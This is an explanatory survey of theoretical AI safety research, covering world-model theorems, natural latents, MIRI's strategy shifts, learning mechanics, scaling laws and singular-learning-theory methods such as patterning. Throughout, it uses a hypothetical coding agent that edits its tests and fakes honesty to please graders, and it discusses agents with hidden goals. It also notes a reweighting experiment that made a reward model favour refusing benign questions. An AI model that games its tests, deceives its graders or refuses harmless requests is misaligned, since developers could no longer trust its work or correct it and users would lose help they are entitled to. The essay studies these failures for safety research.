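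The 2025 theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. The proof also left open what happens when an agent sees only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to that case and to agents that act partly at random, which removes two of the less realistic assumptions.

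### Natural latents: when two agents must share a concept

Two agents can make identical predictions using different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that her concepts translate into those of another, Bob. They model a concept as a latent, a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

Their standard example is a gas at a steady temperature. Take two chunks of the gas, far apart, and let X₁ and X₂ be complete descriptions of the molecules in each. Temperature, written Λ, meets two conditions:

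- **Mediation.** Once you know the temperature, the molecules in one chunk tell you nothing more about those in the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** You can work out the temperature from either chunk alone: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe in the two chunks, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

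The proof is short. In Bob's model, any information the chunks share must pass through his latent. Alice can read the temperature off either chunk, so the chunks share this information and Bob's latent must contain it. For the other direction, Bob's latent could be the full description of the first chunk, which trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of his, she must be able to compute it from the first chunk alone. Bob could equally have chosen the second chunk, so she must also be able to compute it from that one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

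Bob may know more than Alice, since his latent could contain a lot of irrelevant detail along with the temperature. But if his latent is natural too, each latent is a function of the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept in different notation.

The theorem tolerates small errors, which matters because exact natural latents are uncommon. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, then tosses the same coin another 1,000 times. Unless the bias is very slight, you can nearly always tell from either batch which side the coin favours. Any latent that explains the connection between the batches must therefore nearly determine the favoured side.

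The hope for AI safety is that a capable model will have some version of the concepts people care about, and that developers will be able to find them. Wentworth and Lorell have some evidence that concepts converge. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning, and separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This evidence fits the theory but doesn't test it, because nobody has checked whether the two conditions hold in these cases. Nobody has shown that "honest" or "cheating" is a natural latent, either. Even if one of them were, the theorem would guarantee only that a translation exists, and finding it among billions of weights could be very hard.

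### Which results bear on trained networks?

The world-model theorem comes closest. It makes assumptions only about what the agent can do, not about how it was built or trained. If a coding agent can complete long and varied tasks on a computer, it has probably learned a good deal about how that computer behaves, including what happens when it edits a test file. This is still an argument by analogy, because a real computer has far more states than the theory can comfortably handle, its behaviour changes as people install software, and an agent's competence is uneven.

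A more awkward problem is that the theorem assumes the agent pursues whichever goal it is given. An agent that was secretly trying to please its graders might not, so a researcher who inferred a world model from its choices could get a false one. Richens and colleagues have a variant that recovers what the agent itself believes, even if it is mistaken, but the agent must still act consistently on those beliefs in pursuit of the given goal. The method is therefore least reliable for agents with hidden goals, which are the ones developers would most want to examine.

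Natural latents could soon become relevant to trained networks, because researchers could test the idea on them. They could take a quantity that a network appears to represent, measure how nearly it satisfies mediation and redundancy, and check whether other networks also represent it. A good match would help applied interpretability researchers decide which concepts to look for, and repeated failures would also be informative.

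Researchers can't yet conclude much about trained networks from logical induction or infra-Bayesianism. They can ask a language model for the odds on remote digits of pi, or check that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 100%, but the theorems give no reason to expect it to pass, because gradient descent doesn't search for prices that no trader can exploit. The theorems provide useful standards for judging a reasoner, but knowing the standards isn't enough to let a developer train a model that meets them. None of these results solves the shutdown problem.

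### MIRI's change of course

The programme began at MIRI, which made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. MIRI has since given up on the work in a sense, but people easily confuse two separate decisions it made.

The first concerned a different project, a mostly unpublished line of research that MIRI began in 2017 to find foundations for AI that people could align without relying on gradient descent. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected. In the fuller strategy update that month, Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

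That was not a judgment on logical induction or embedded agency. In the same update, MIRI names infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, both part of agent foundations, as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames are a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment.

The second decision did concern agent foundations. MIRI announced in 2024 that its new top priority was public communication and policy change, because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development. That June, MIRI (2024) said that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results soon enough,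 given how quickly AI was advancing. MIRI had considered keeping the team under its legal and financial umbrella, with separate funding, but decided against it.

Abram Demski, who was on the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that more than a month later Demski had no funding.

MIRI's stated objection was to the pace of the work, which has been slow. The team left eight years after the logical induction paper, and it is hard to point to a training or monitoring method that the research produced in that time. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, still called the team a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency. The same employee thought that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had led to essentially nothing.

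The work now goes on in scattered places. Demski still studies trust between agents, and Wentworth and Lorell work on natural latents. According to the *Agent foundations* index on the forum LessWrong, Altair runs a research fellowship called Dovetail, Cole Wyeth is extending the theory of AIXI, and Kosoy was recruiting people to mentor as recently as January 2026. The index also lists sharp criticism from people who know the subject well, including David Matolcsi's *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* and Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural*. Infra-Bayesian research had a base for a while at ALTER, an Israeli organisation, but ALTER (2024) was already separating that work from its own. The world-model theorem, the result most relevant to trained systems, came from four researchers at Google DeepMind.

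## Does neural network training follow laws that theory can derive?

The theorems of agent foundations describe what an agent believes or can do, but barely address how training produced it. Learning mechanics, a theory that Simon and colleagues propose, starts with gradient descent and works forwards to the trained network. It is modelled on mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts how objects move under forces. Training moves a network through the space of possible weights, the gradient acts as the force, and the network settles where the loss is low.

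Simon and colleagues want to predict totals and averages, such as the loss at each stage of training, the order in which a network learns things, and the coarse structure of its internal representations. They don't expect to track every weight, just as a physicist doesn't track every molecule to predict the pressure of a gas. They also prefer accurate predictions about typical cases to guarantees about the worst case. This preference is usually sensible in engineering, but it limits what the theory can do for safety, because a very rare failure hardly changes an average.

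They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and other networks become simple when they are infinitely large. A few measurements of real networks follow short formulas. Theorists have also worked out how some settings that engineers choose before training should change with a network's size. Finally, networks with different designs and training data often end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

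If networks do converge like this, a theory worked out for one model is more likely to hold for others. The evidence for convergence is mixed. Language models' internal representations seem to become more like those of vision models as the language models improve, but Simon and colleagues note that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

### A network simple enough to solve

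A deep linear network is an ordinary network without its nonlinear steps, so each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Extra layers don't let it compute anything a single layer couldn't, but they change how it learns, because the weights in different layers multiply each other.

The smallest example has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and turns an input x into the output w₂w₁x. Suppose the right answer is always s times x. Call s the true strength of the feature and u = w₁w₂ the strength that the network has learned so far. With inputs of average size 1, the loss is ½(s − u)². If the training steps are very small, gradient descent changes the weights smoothly:

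dw₁/dt = w₂(s − u) and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − u)

By the product rule, u changes at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(s − u). Weights that start equal stay equal, so w₁² and w₂² are both equal to u, which gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow at first because u is tiny, and slow at the end because s − u is tiny. Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows until it fills its habitat. Starting from u₀, the network reaches half the true strength at time

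ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

The table follows a network that learns two features independently, each starting at a strength of 0.001. The feature with s = 2 reaches half its final strength at time 1.9, while the one with s = 0.5 does not reach half until time 6.2.

| Time | Learned strength of the strong feature (s = 2) | Learned strength of the weak feature (s = 0.5) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.12 |
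| 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.007 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.43 | 0.003 |

The loss drops sharply between times 1 and 3, barely moves for a while, then drops again as the network learns the weak feature. A one-layer network has no steps because its equation is du/dt = s − u, so both features reach half strength at about time 0.7. The steps therefore come from depth, and smaller starting weights make them more pronounced. Starting from a millionth instead of a thousandth increases the gap between the two half-strength times from 4.3 to 9.5.

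Andrew Saxe, who now leads the Principia agenda, showed with colleagues in 2014 that the training of much larger linear networks splits into separate equations of this kind, one for each feature. The result relies on the strong assumptions that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the starting weights line up with the task. Still, Simon and colleagues report very similar behaviour in ordinary nonlinear networks, which often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

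The toy network also shows how a check partway through training can mislead. At time 3, it has learned 99% of the strong feature and 4% of the weak one. If a coding agent's habit of editing its tests behaved like the weak feature, a developer who checked then would see almost no sign of it. This is only an analogy, since features in a language model interact and nobody knows how to measure the strength of such a habit.

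### Lazy and rich learning in very wide networks

The width of a layer is its number of neurons. Suppose a network's output is the sum of n weights, which start as random numbers of size about 1, half of them negative. The positive and negative weights mostly cancel, leaving a total of size about √n. Engineers can multiply the sum by 1/√n to keep the output's size at about 1.

Training now has to raise the output by 1. It can do so by raising every weight by 1/√n, because these changes all push the same way and don't cancel:

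n weights × a change of 1/√n × the multiplier 1/√n = 1

With 10,000 neurons, each weight changes by 0.01. As the network gets wider, the change in each weight shrinks towards zero, but the output still changes by 1. Theorists call this lazy learning.

Lazy networks are easy to study because their weights barely move during training. The output is therefore almost a linear function of the weights, and training becomes a version of linear regression, which statisticians have long understood. Theorists can predict quite accurately how such a network will perform on new data. But its hidden neurons respond to data almost exactly as they did when the weights were random, so the network hasn't learned new features. Real networks do learn features, and calculations that assume lazy learning often overestimate how many examples they need.

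If the multiplier is 1/n instead, every weight has to change by about 1, which is as large as its initial value. This is rich learning, in which neurons specialise and the network reorganises around patterns in the data.

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows both kinds in one small network. They trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three target neurons. A falling loss therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned new features.

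Lazy learning may matter more in practice than this suggests. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are close to lazy learning during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model that already predicts text well. If so, the easiest part of the theory may apply to a stage where developers shape behaviour. This evidence does not justify assuming the same of the long reinforcement learning runs that produce coding agents.

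Much of this work depends on an assumption that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a real network is a rough approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a weather model's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely. Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted if finite size gave a network a benefit that engineers could not get in any other way.

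### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Engineers have to choose a learning rate before training starts, and a bad choice can ruin an expensive run. They want to find a good value on a small model and reuse it on a large one, but under the usual conventions, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

A rough calculation explains why. Many training methods for language models change each weight by about the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. If a neuron has n inputs and the changes to its weights all push its output in the same direction, the output moves by about n × η. Doubling the network's width doubles n and therefore doubles this change, so the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. A rate of 0.01 that works at a width of 256 becomes about 0.0003 at a width of 8,192.

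The maximal update parametrisation, or µP, extends this reasoning to the whole network. Greg Yang and colleagues wrote each setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, then asked which powers would keep training useful and stable as the width went to infinity. Every choice that met this condition led to either lazy or rich learning, and µP is the choice that gives rich learning. In a test on language models of different widths, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant under µP, so engineers could tune a narrow model and use the same learning rate for a wider one.

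This is probably the best example of a calculation about infinite networks providing instructions for real ones. The explanation is still incomplete, because a result about infinite width doesn't show why the method works so well at the widths engineers use. Later work suggests that the best settings depend largely on a few statistics that stabilise quickly as networks get wider.

The learning rate also appears in a law about the shape of the loss. Take the one-weight network from earlier, with loss (w − 3)² and a starting weight of 5. At a learning rate η of 1.1, the first step takes the weight to 0.6, and each step leaves it further from 3 than the last. For a simple curve like this one, training becomes unstable once the curvature exceeds 2/η. When researchers train real networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near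 it.

Theorists can now explain why the curvature stops there, and their predictions of the network's path closely match experiments. Their proofs that the curvature rises cover only deep linear networks, and they have no good quantitative explanation of the rise in realistic networks.

### Scaling laws: useful but not derived

The field's best-known laws relate a model's loss to the computing power, data and number of weights that go into it. In the simplest form, where C is the amount of computing and A and b are constants,

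loss = A × C^(−b)

If the exponent b is 0.05, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so developers can train several small models and extend the line to estimate the loss of a much larger one.

Nobody has derived these laws from first principles in a realistic setting. Theorists have tried to explain b by the number of dimensions in the data, by the way networks pack many features into few neurons, and by patterns in how often different parts of a task occur. The network's design and training method may also affect b. Simon and colleagues think the decisive test is to predict b before measuring it, which no theory can yet do reliably. They remain optimistic because many laws of physics, including Kepler's, began as unexplained regularities. But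 it is hard to predict when an unexplained law will stop holding, and recent data from OpenAI show why that matters.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's loss figures from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the small piece of text that came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, equivalent to giving the right continuation a 37% chance each time. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. The model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, equivalent to a 47% chance.

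*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, for METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, but takes about one at the new rate.

This acceleration departs from the simplest scaling law. Under the formula above, if a developer's computing power grew by a constant factor each year, the loss would fall by a little less every year. But the formula applies to a fixed way of building and training models, and OpenAI changed both its methods and how fast its computing power grew. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

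The forum user gw (2026) gives a similar account in *gw's Shortform*, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used its idle computing capacity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

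New methods can change the slope of a scaling law as well as its starting point. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help more as training runs get larger. In his hypothetical example, a new design is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If the old exponent was 0.05, the new one over that range would be about 0.056. A developer who extrapolated using the old exponent would then overestimate the large model's loss.

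So the acceleration is consistent with scaling laws, but it shows how little they protect against surprise. A developer in 2025 could have known the formula perfectly and still missed what happened in 2026, because the formula takes as given the things that changed. A derived law might show how A and b depend on a model's design and training data, but it still wouldn't predict when a company will fix its pretraining problems or buy more chips.

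Predicting the loss is also much easier than predicting what a model can do. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-discoverer of scaling laws, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

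Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a pretraining loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. If a coding agent learns to cheat during reinforcement learning, its pretraining loss won't show it.

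### What a theory might do for safety

Simon and colleagues want a theory for scientific, engineering and safety reasons. They think that governments will probably need to regulate powerful AI in some form, and that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate. A theory that identified the important variables in a large model could give regulators and developers something definite to measure.

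They also hope to support mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to identify the features and step-by-step procedures inside a trained network. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They think researchers in singular learning theory want the same kind of foundation but use different mathematics.

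Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in its internal activity, and that only a few concepts are active at once. If an auditor looks inside the coding agent for a concept like "edit the tests" and finds nothing, the failed search is some evidence that the agent lacks the concept when these assumptions hold, but may mean very little when they don't. A theory of training might show when they hold and how networks form such concepts.

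This is a reasonable but distant hope. Simon and colleagues list defining a "feature" precisely as an open problem. They also ask whether we can learn anything useful about reinforcement learning, which seems to cause much of the worrying behaviour, from solvable networks.

### Has deep learning theory been useful?

The most detailed criticism of the proposal is *Quick Paper Review*, by the Alignment Forum user LawrenceC, a friendly reader. LawrenceC finds it easier to believe that there will be *some* theory than that it will be broad or useful, and argues that the research has so far mostly led to more research of the same kind, which explains things engineers already knew.

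LawrenceC accepts µP as the notable exception, but adds that people can find the same rules by experiment or with simple toy models. Engineers who train language models told LawrenceC that the academic theory hadn't helped them, but Simon and colleagues count µP among the results that are already useful for large models. Frontier developers publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders can't easily tell how useful the theory has been.

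The point about toy models is less damaging to the case for theory than it looks. LawrenceC's toy model is a multilayer linear network, a tool that researchers in learning mechanics themselves favour. If a few lines of algebra about a linear network give engineers the right learning rate, that is a success for theory, though it counts against the much heavier mathematics that came with µP.

LawrenceC's other complaint matters more for safety. Learning mechanics doesn't try to find the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network. Simon and colleagues would largely agree, since they leave that job to interpretability. Even if learning mechanics succeeded completely, it might tell a developer how models trained in a certain way tend to turn out, but not whether a particular coding agent is trying to write a compiler or just to pass the tests.

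One commenter on the review argues instead that because theorists now understand the learning process fairly well and still can't say much about frontier language models, the missing complexity is probably in the data. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work that out from the tasks' loss functions alone. A theory of data would provide one, and might then predict which habits carry over from one task to another.

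LawrenceC's reply begins with a 2016 experiment in which networks easily learned training examples with random labels. No network can generalise from random labels, because there is no pattern to find. Since the same networks generalise well from real labels, any explanation of generalisation has to refer to what they are learning as well as how they learn. Theorists have known this for a decade, so LawrenceC sees no reason to credit the newer mathematics with the discovery.

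LawrenceC also doubts that so much mathematics was necessary. Much simpler toy models of superposition, the packing of many features into few neurons, led to interpretability methods that at least one frontier developer uses in production. If sophisticated theories of learning have been so little use, it isn't clear why a theory of data would do better. LawrenceC also points out that the learner matters, because a rock won't generalise from any amount of data.

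Simon and colleagues had already responded to the demand for a theory of data by saying that the field needs both that and a theory of training, and LawrenceC agrees that the two would complement each other. This seems true for the coding agent too, since how far its cheating spreads presumably depends on which training tasks rewarded cheating and on how gradient descent generalises from those tasks to others. After more reading, LawrenceC became slightly more positive about deep learning theory, at least about the part that treats the neurons of a very wide network as a population.

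## Can the geometry of training explain what a network learns?

The two-weight network from earlier turns an input x into w₂w₁x. If the right answer is 2x, the weights could be 1 and 2, 4 and 0.5, or −1 and −2, and the outputs would be identical. The perfect solutions form a curve, and the weights can move along it without changing the loss.

Larger networks have much more of this freedom. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the outputs unchanged. If a neuron always outputs zero, its outgoing weights can take any value. Researchers call this freedom degeneracy, and they call models that have it singular. Classical statistics mostly assumes that every setting of the weights gives a different model, so it handles neural networks badly. In a 2009 book, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out singular learning theory, which doesn't make that assumption. Learning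 mechanics follows the path that training takes, while singular learning theory is mostly about where training could end up and how much room there is around each endpoint.

### Measuring the room around a solution

The central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ (lambda). Around a solution, the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the solution's loss fill some volume. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Here are three examples with two weights and a solution at zero.

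| Loss | Settings with a loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc with area proportional to ε | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | A stretched disc with area proportional to ε^(3/4) | 3/4 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | A strip with area proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, each direction in which it rises as a fourth power adds 1/4, and each direction in which it stays constant adds nothing. In a classical model, λ is half the number of weights, but in a neural network it can be far lower.

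In this theory, the solutions training favours depend on how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance falls, which λ measures. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by about a thousand if λ is 10, and by about a trillion if λ is 40. People often summarise the theory as saying that training favours flat solutions, but this is only roughly right. Losses of w² and w²/1,000 both have a λ of 1/2, although one curve is a thousand times flatter than the other.

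### When more data changes the answer

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights instead of settling on one setting. As data come in, the learner shifts belief towards settings that predict the data well. A solution therefore gains from fitting well, and also from having many neighbours that fit almost as well. After n examples, the neighbours that count are those with a loss within about 1/n of the solution's, and their volume is about n^(−λ). The learner's belief in the whole neighbourhood is then roughly proportional to

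e^(−nL) × n^(−λ)

Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives Watanabe's approximation for the free energy, F:

F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example at the solution, and log is the natural logarithm. The learner favours the solution with the lowest F. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives a version that also includes some smaller terms.

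Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 40. B fits slightly better, but the volume of nearby parameters with almost the same loss is much smaller.

| Training examples | F for A | F for B | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169 | 366 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,268 | A |
| 31,000 | 3,203 | 3,204 | Nearly tied |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,461 | B |

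The changeover is abrupt. By this formula, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 in favour of A at 30,000 examples and more than 6,000 to 1 in favour of B at 32,000. The smaller terms and random variation in the sample would shift the exact point of the changeover.

The safety worry is that A and B could behave very differently outside training. Suppose A is a coding agent that tries to write working programs, and B is one that tries to satisfy its graders, who sometimes approve code that only looks right. B would then have a slightly lower loss, and might well be more complicated because it has to model the graders too. If so, more training data would turn an honest agent into a dishonest one, and a developer watching the loss would see it improve by 0.01. The change could also be from dishonest to honest, if pleasing the graders were the simpler solution and honesty fit the data better. Nobody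 knows how to calculate λ for "honest" and "only looks honest", but a developer who could track λ during training might at least notice that something had changed.

If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the formula favours the one with the lower λ regardless of the amount of data, and that solution is not guaranteed to be the honest one.

### How to estimate λ for a real network

Researchers can't measure volumes directly in a space with billions of dimensions, so they estimate the local learning coefficient, which is λ for the region around one set of trained weights. Edmund Lau and colleagues developed the estimator they use.

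1. Start at the trained weights and record the loss.
2. Take small gradient steps with random noise added to each one, plus a pull back towards the trained weights so that the sampler stays nearby.
3. Average the loss over many of the settings that the sampler visits.
4. Compute the estimate:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

The number β controls how strongly the data, rather than the noise, influence the sampler. Suppose nβ is 1,000, the trained network's loss is 2.00 and the average loss over the samples is 2.02. The estimate of λ is then 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. In the simplest case, each direction in which the data constrain the weights adds about 1/(2nβ), here 0.0005, to the average loss and 1/2 to λ. A rise of 0.02 therefore means about 40 such directions, which gives a λ of about 20.

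### From reading a network to shaping it

Much of the safety work on this theory comes from the research group Timaeus. In 2026 its leaders joined researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to found a larger non-profit, Resolution. Timaeus's reasoning, set out in the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, is that alignment methods in practice are ordinary training methods with different data, so developers need to know how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour.

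The early experiments used very small models. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers and 16 attention heads, which are the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that estimates of the local learning coefficient identified stages of learning in small transformers like this one. Researchers could also distinguish heads with different roles by using a version of the coefficient computed separately for each head.

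Timaeus then developed susceptibilities, which measure how some property of the network would respond if a training example counted for slightly more. A direct measurement would mean retraining the network once for every example. The shortcut is to watch the sampler as it wanders near the trained weights:

susceptibility = −covariance(property, loss on the example − average loss)

If the property tends to be low when the network does unusually well on the example, giving the example more weight should lower the property. The name comes from physics, where it refers, for instance, to how a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

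*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used susceptibilities to draw a map of the 3-million-parameter model. Each piece of text gets 16 numbers, one per attention head, and pieces with similar numbers lie close together. Long runs of spaces formed a fin on the map. Wang and Murfet retrained the model on text without such runs, and the fin lost its orderly shape. They also added long runs of closing brackets to the data, and a new fin appeared. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a public model with 14 million parameters. Wang and Murfet report that half of the clusters matched features that a different interpretability method had found in a larger Pythia model, which is decent evidence that the clusters are real.

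Patterning runs the calculation backwards. Researchers choose a change they want in the network, then solve for the reweighting of the training data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that detects a repeated phrase and copies whatever followed it last time. When they gave no weight to the training text that most engaged the circuit, the circuit barely formed. When they gave that text four times its normal weight, the circuit formed earlier, and the models often had three induction heads instead of one or two.

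Their other experiment is closer to the problem of the coding agent. They trained small transformers to judge whether brackets were correctly nested, but left out of the training data sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. They then tested the networks on the omitted sequences to see which rule each had learned.

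On the original data, the networks got an average of 31% of those sequences right, and most of the networks were counting. Wang and Murfet then added sequences that were correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. These raised the local learning coefficient of the nesting solution but barely changed that of the counting solution. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count. Adding different sequences, meant to favour nesting, raised the average to 50%.

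This control is impressive because the two rules agreed on every example that Wang and Murfet added. But it was much easier to eliminate the correct rule than to promote it. The addition that promoted nesting was supposed to work by raising the counting solution's coefficient. Instead, it lowered both coefficients, and lowered nesting's more. Wang and Murfet suspect that the change to the data was too large for a theory that describes small changes.

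### A test on a 9-billion-parameter model

The newest work addresses a practical problem: reward models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Chatbots trained with reward models that have this bias learn to write such answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove the bias from a reward model based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They estimated susceptibilities for 74,508 training pairs, gave each pair a new weight and trained the model again.

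They tested it on RM-Bench, where the model must pick the correct answer from each pair. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Type of pair | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the right answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal: both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard: the wrong answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |
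| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The gap between easy and hard pairs fell from 45 points to 17, so the model relied less on style. But it lost about as much on the easy pairs as it gained on the hard ones, so it didn't become a better judge. Its scores on questions about code hardly changed. Besides reweighting the pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the about 5% that got negative weights.

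The method had an alarming side effect on questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, which a model should answer. On the easy pairs of this type, accuracy fell from 96% to 52%. Wang and colleagues checked the weights and found that the method had heavily downweighted 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. When they restored those pairs to normal weight, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on hard pairs remained. Being able to trace a fault to particular training examples and then confirm it may be more useful to a developer than the gain.

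The same weights worked nearly as well on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the largest model in this line of work, where accuracy on hard pairs rose by 13.6 points. The researchers had computed susceptibilities only for the 9-billion-parameter model, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. On Meta's Llama 3.1, which has a different design, the gain was 2.8 points. SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses formatting features inside a finished model, needs no retraining and has gained up to 13.2 points on hard pairs with another reward model. The experiment therefore shows that patterning works at this scale, but it doesn't show that fixing this bias requires singular learning theory.

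### Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian learner?

Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent follows a single path from a random start and may never get near the solution with the lowest free energy. Wang and Murfet call the link between the two a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* defends the Bayesian learner as an idealisation, to be judged by whether its predictions hold for networks trained in the usual way.

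The bracket experiment is some evidence that they do, because Wang and Murfet trained the networks by gradient descent and the results moved in the direction they wanted. But on the original data, some networks learned to nest and others to count, depending on their starting weights and the order of the examples. With equal losses and plenty of data, a Bayesian learner would nearly always choose the solution with the lower coefficient unless the two coefficients were very close. So random starting conditions apparently matter more for real networks than the theory implies.

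The formula is also an approximation for very large n, and it doesn't show how large n must be. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a version that holds for finite amounts of data. Exact values of λ are hard to derive even for simple networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits for networks with only three layers, so researchers have no known value to check an estimate for a language model against.

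### How reliable are the estimates?

Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the estimator on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the sampler was no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained network. When they strengthened the pull towards the trained weights enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little except the pull itself. They got better measurements by fixing in advance a region where the predictions stay nearly the same and using only samples from inside it.

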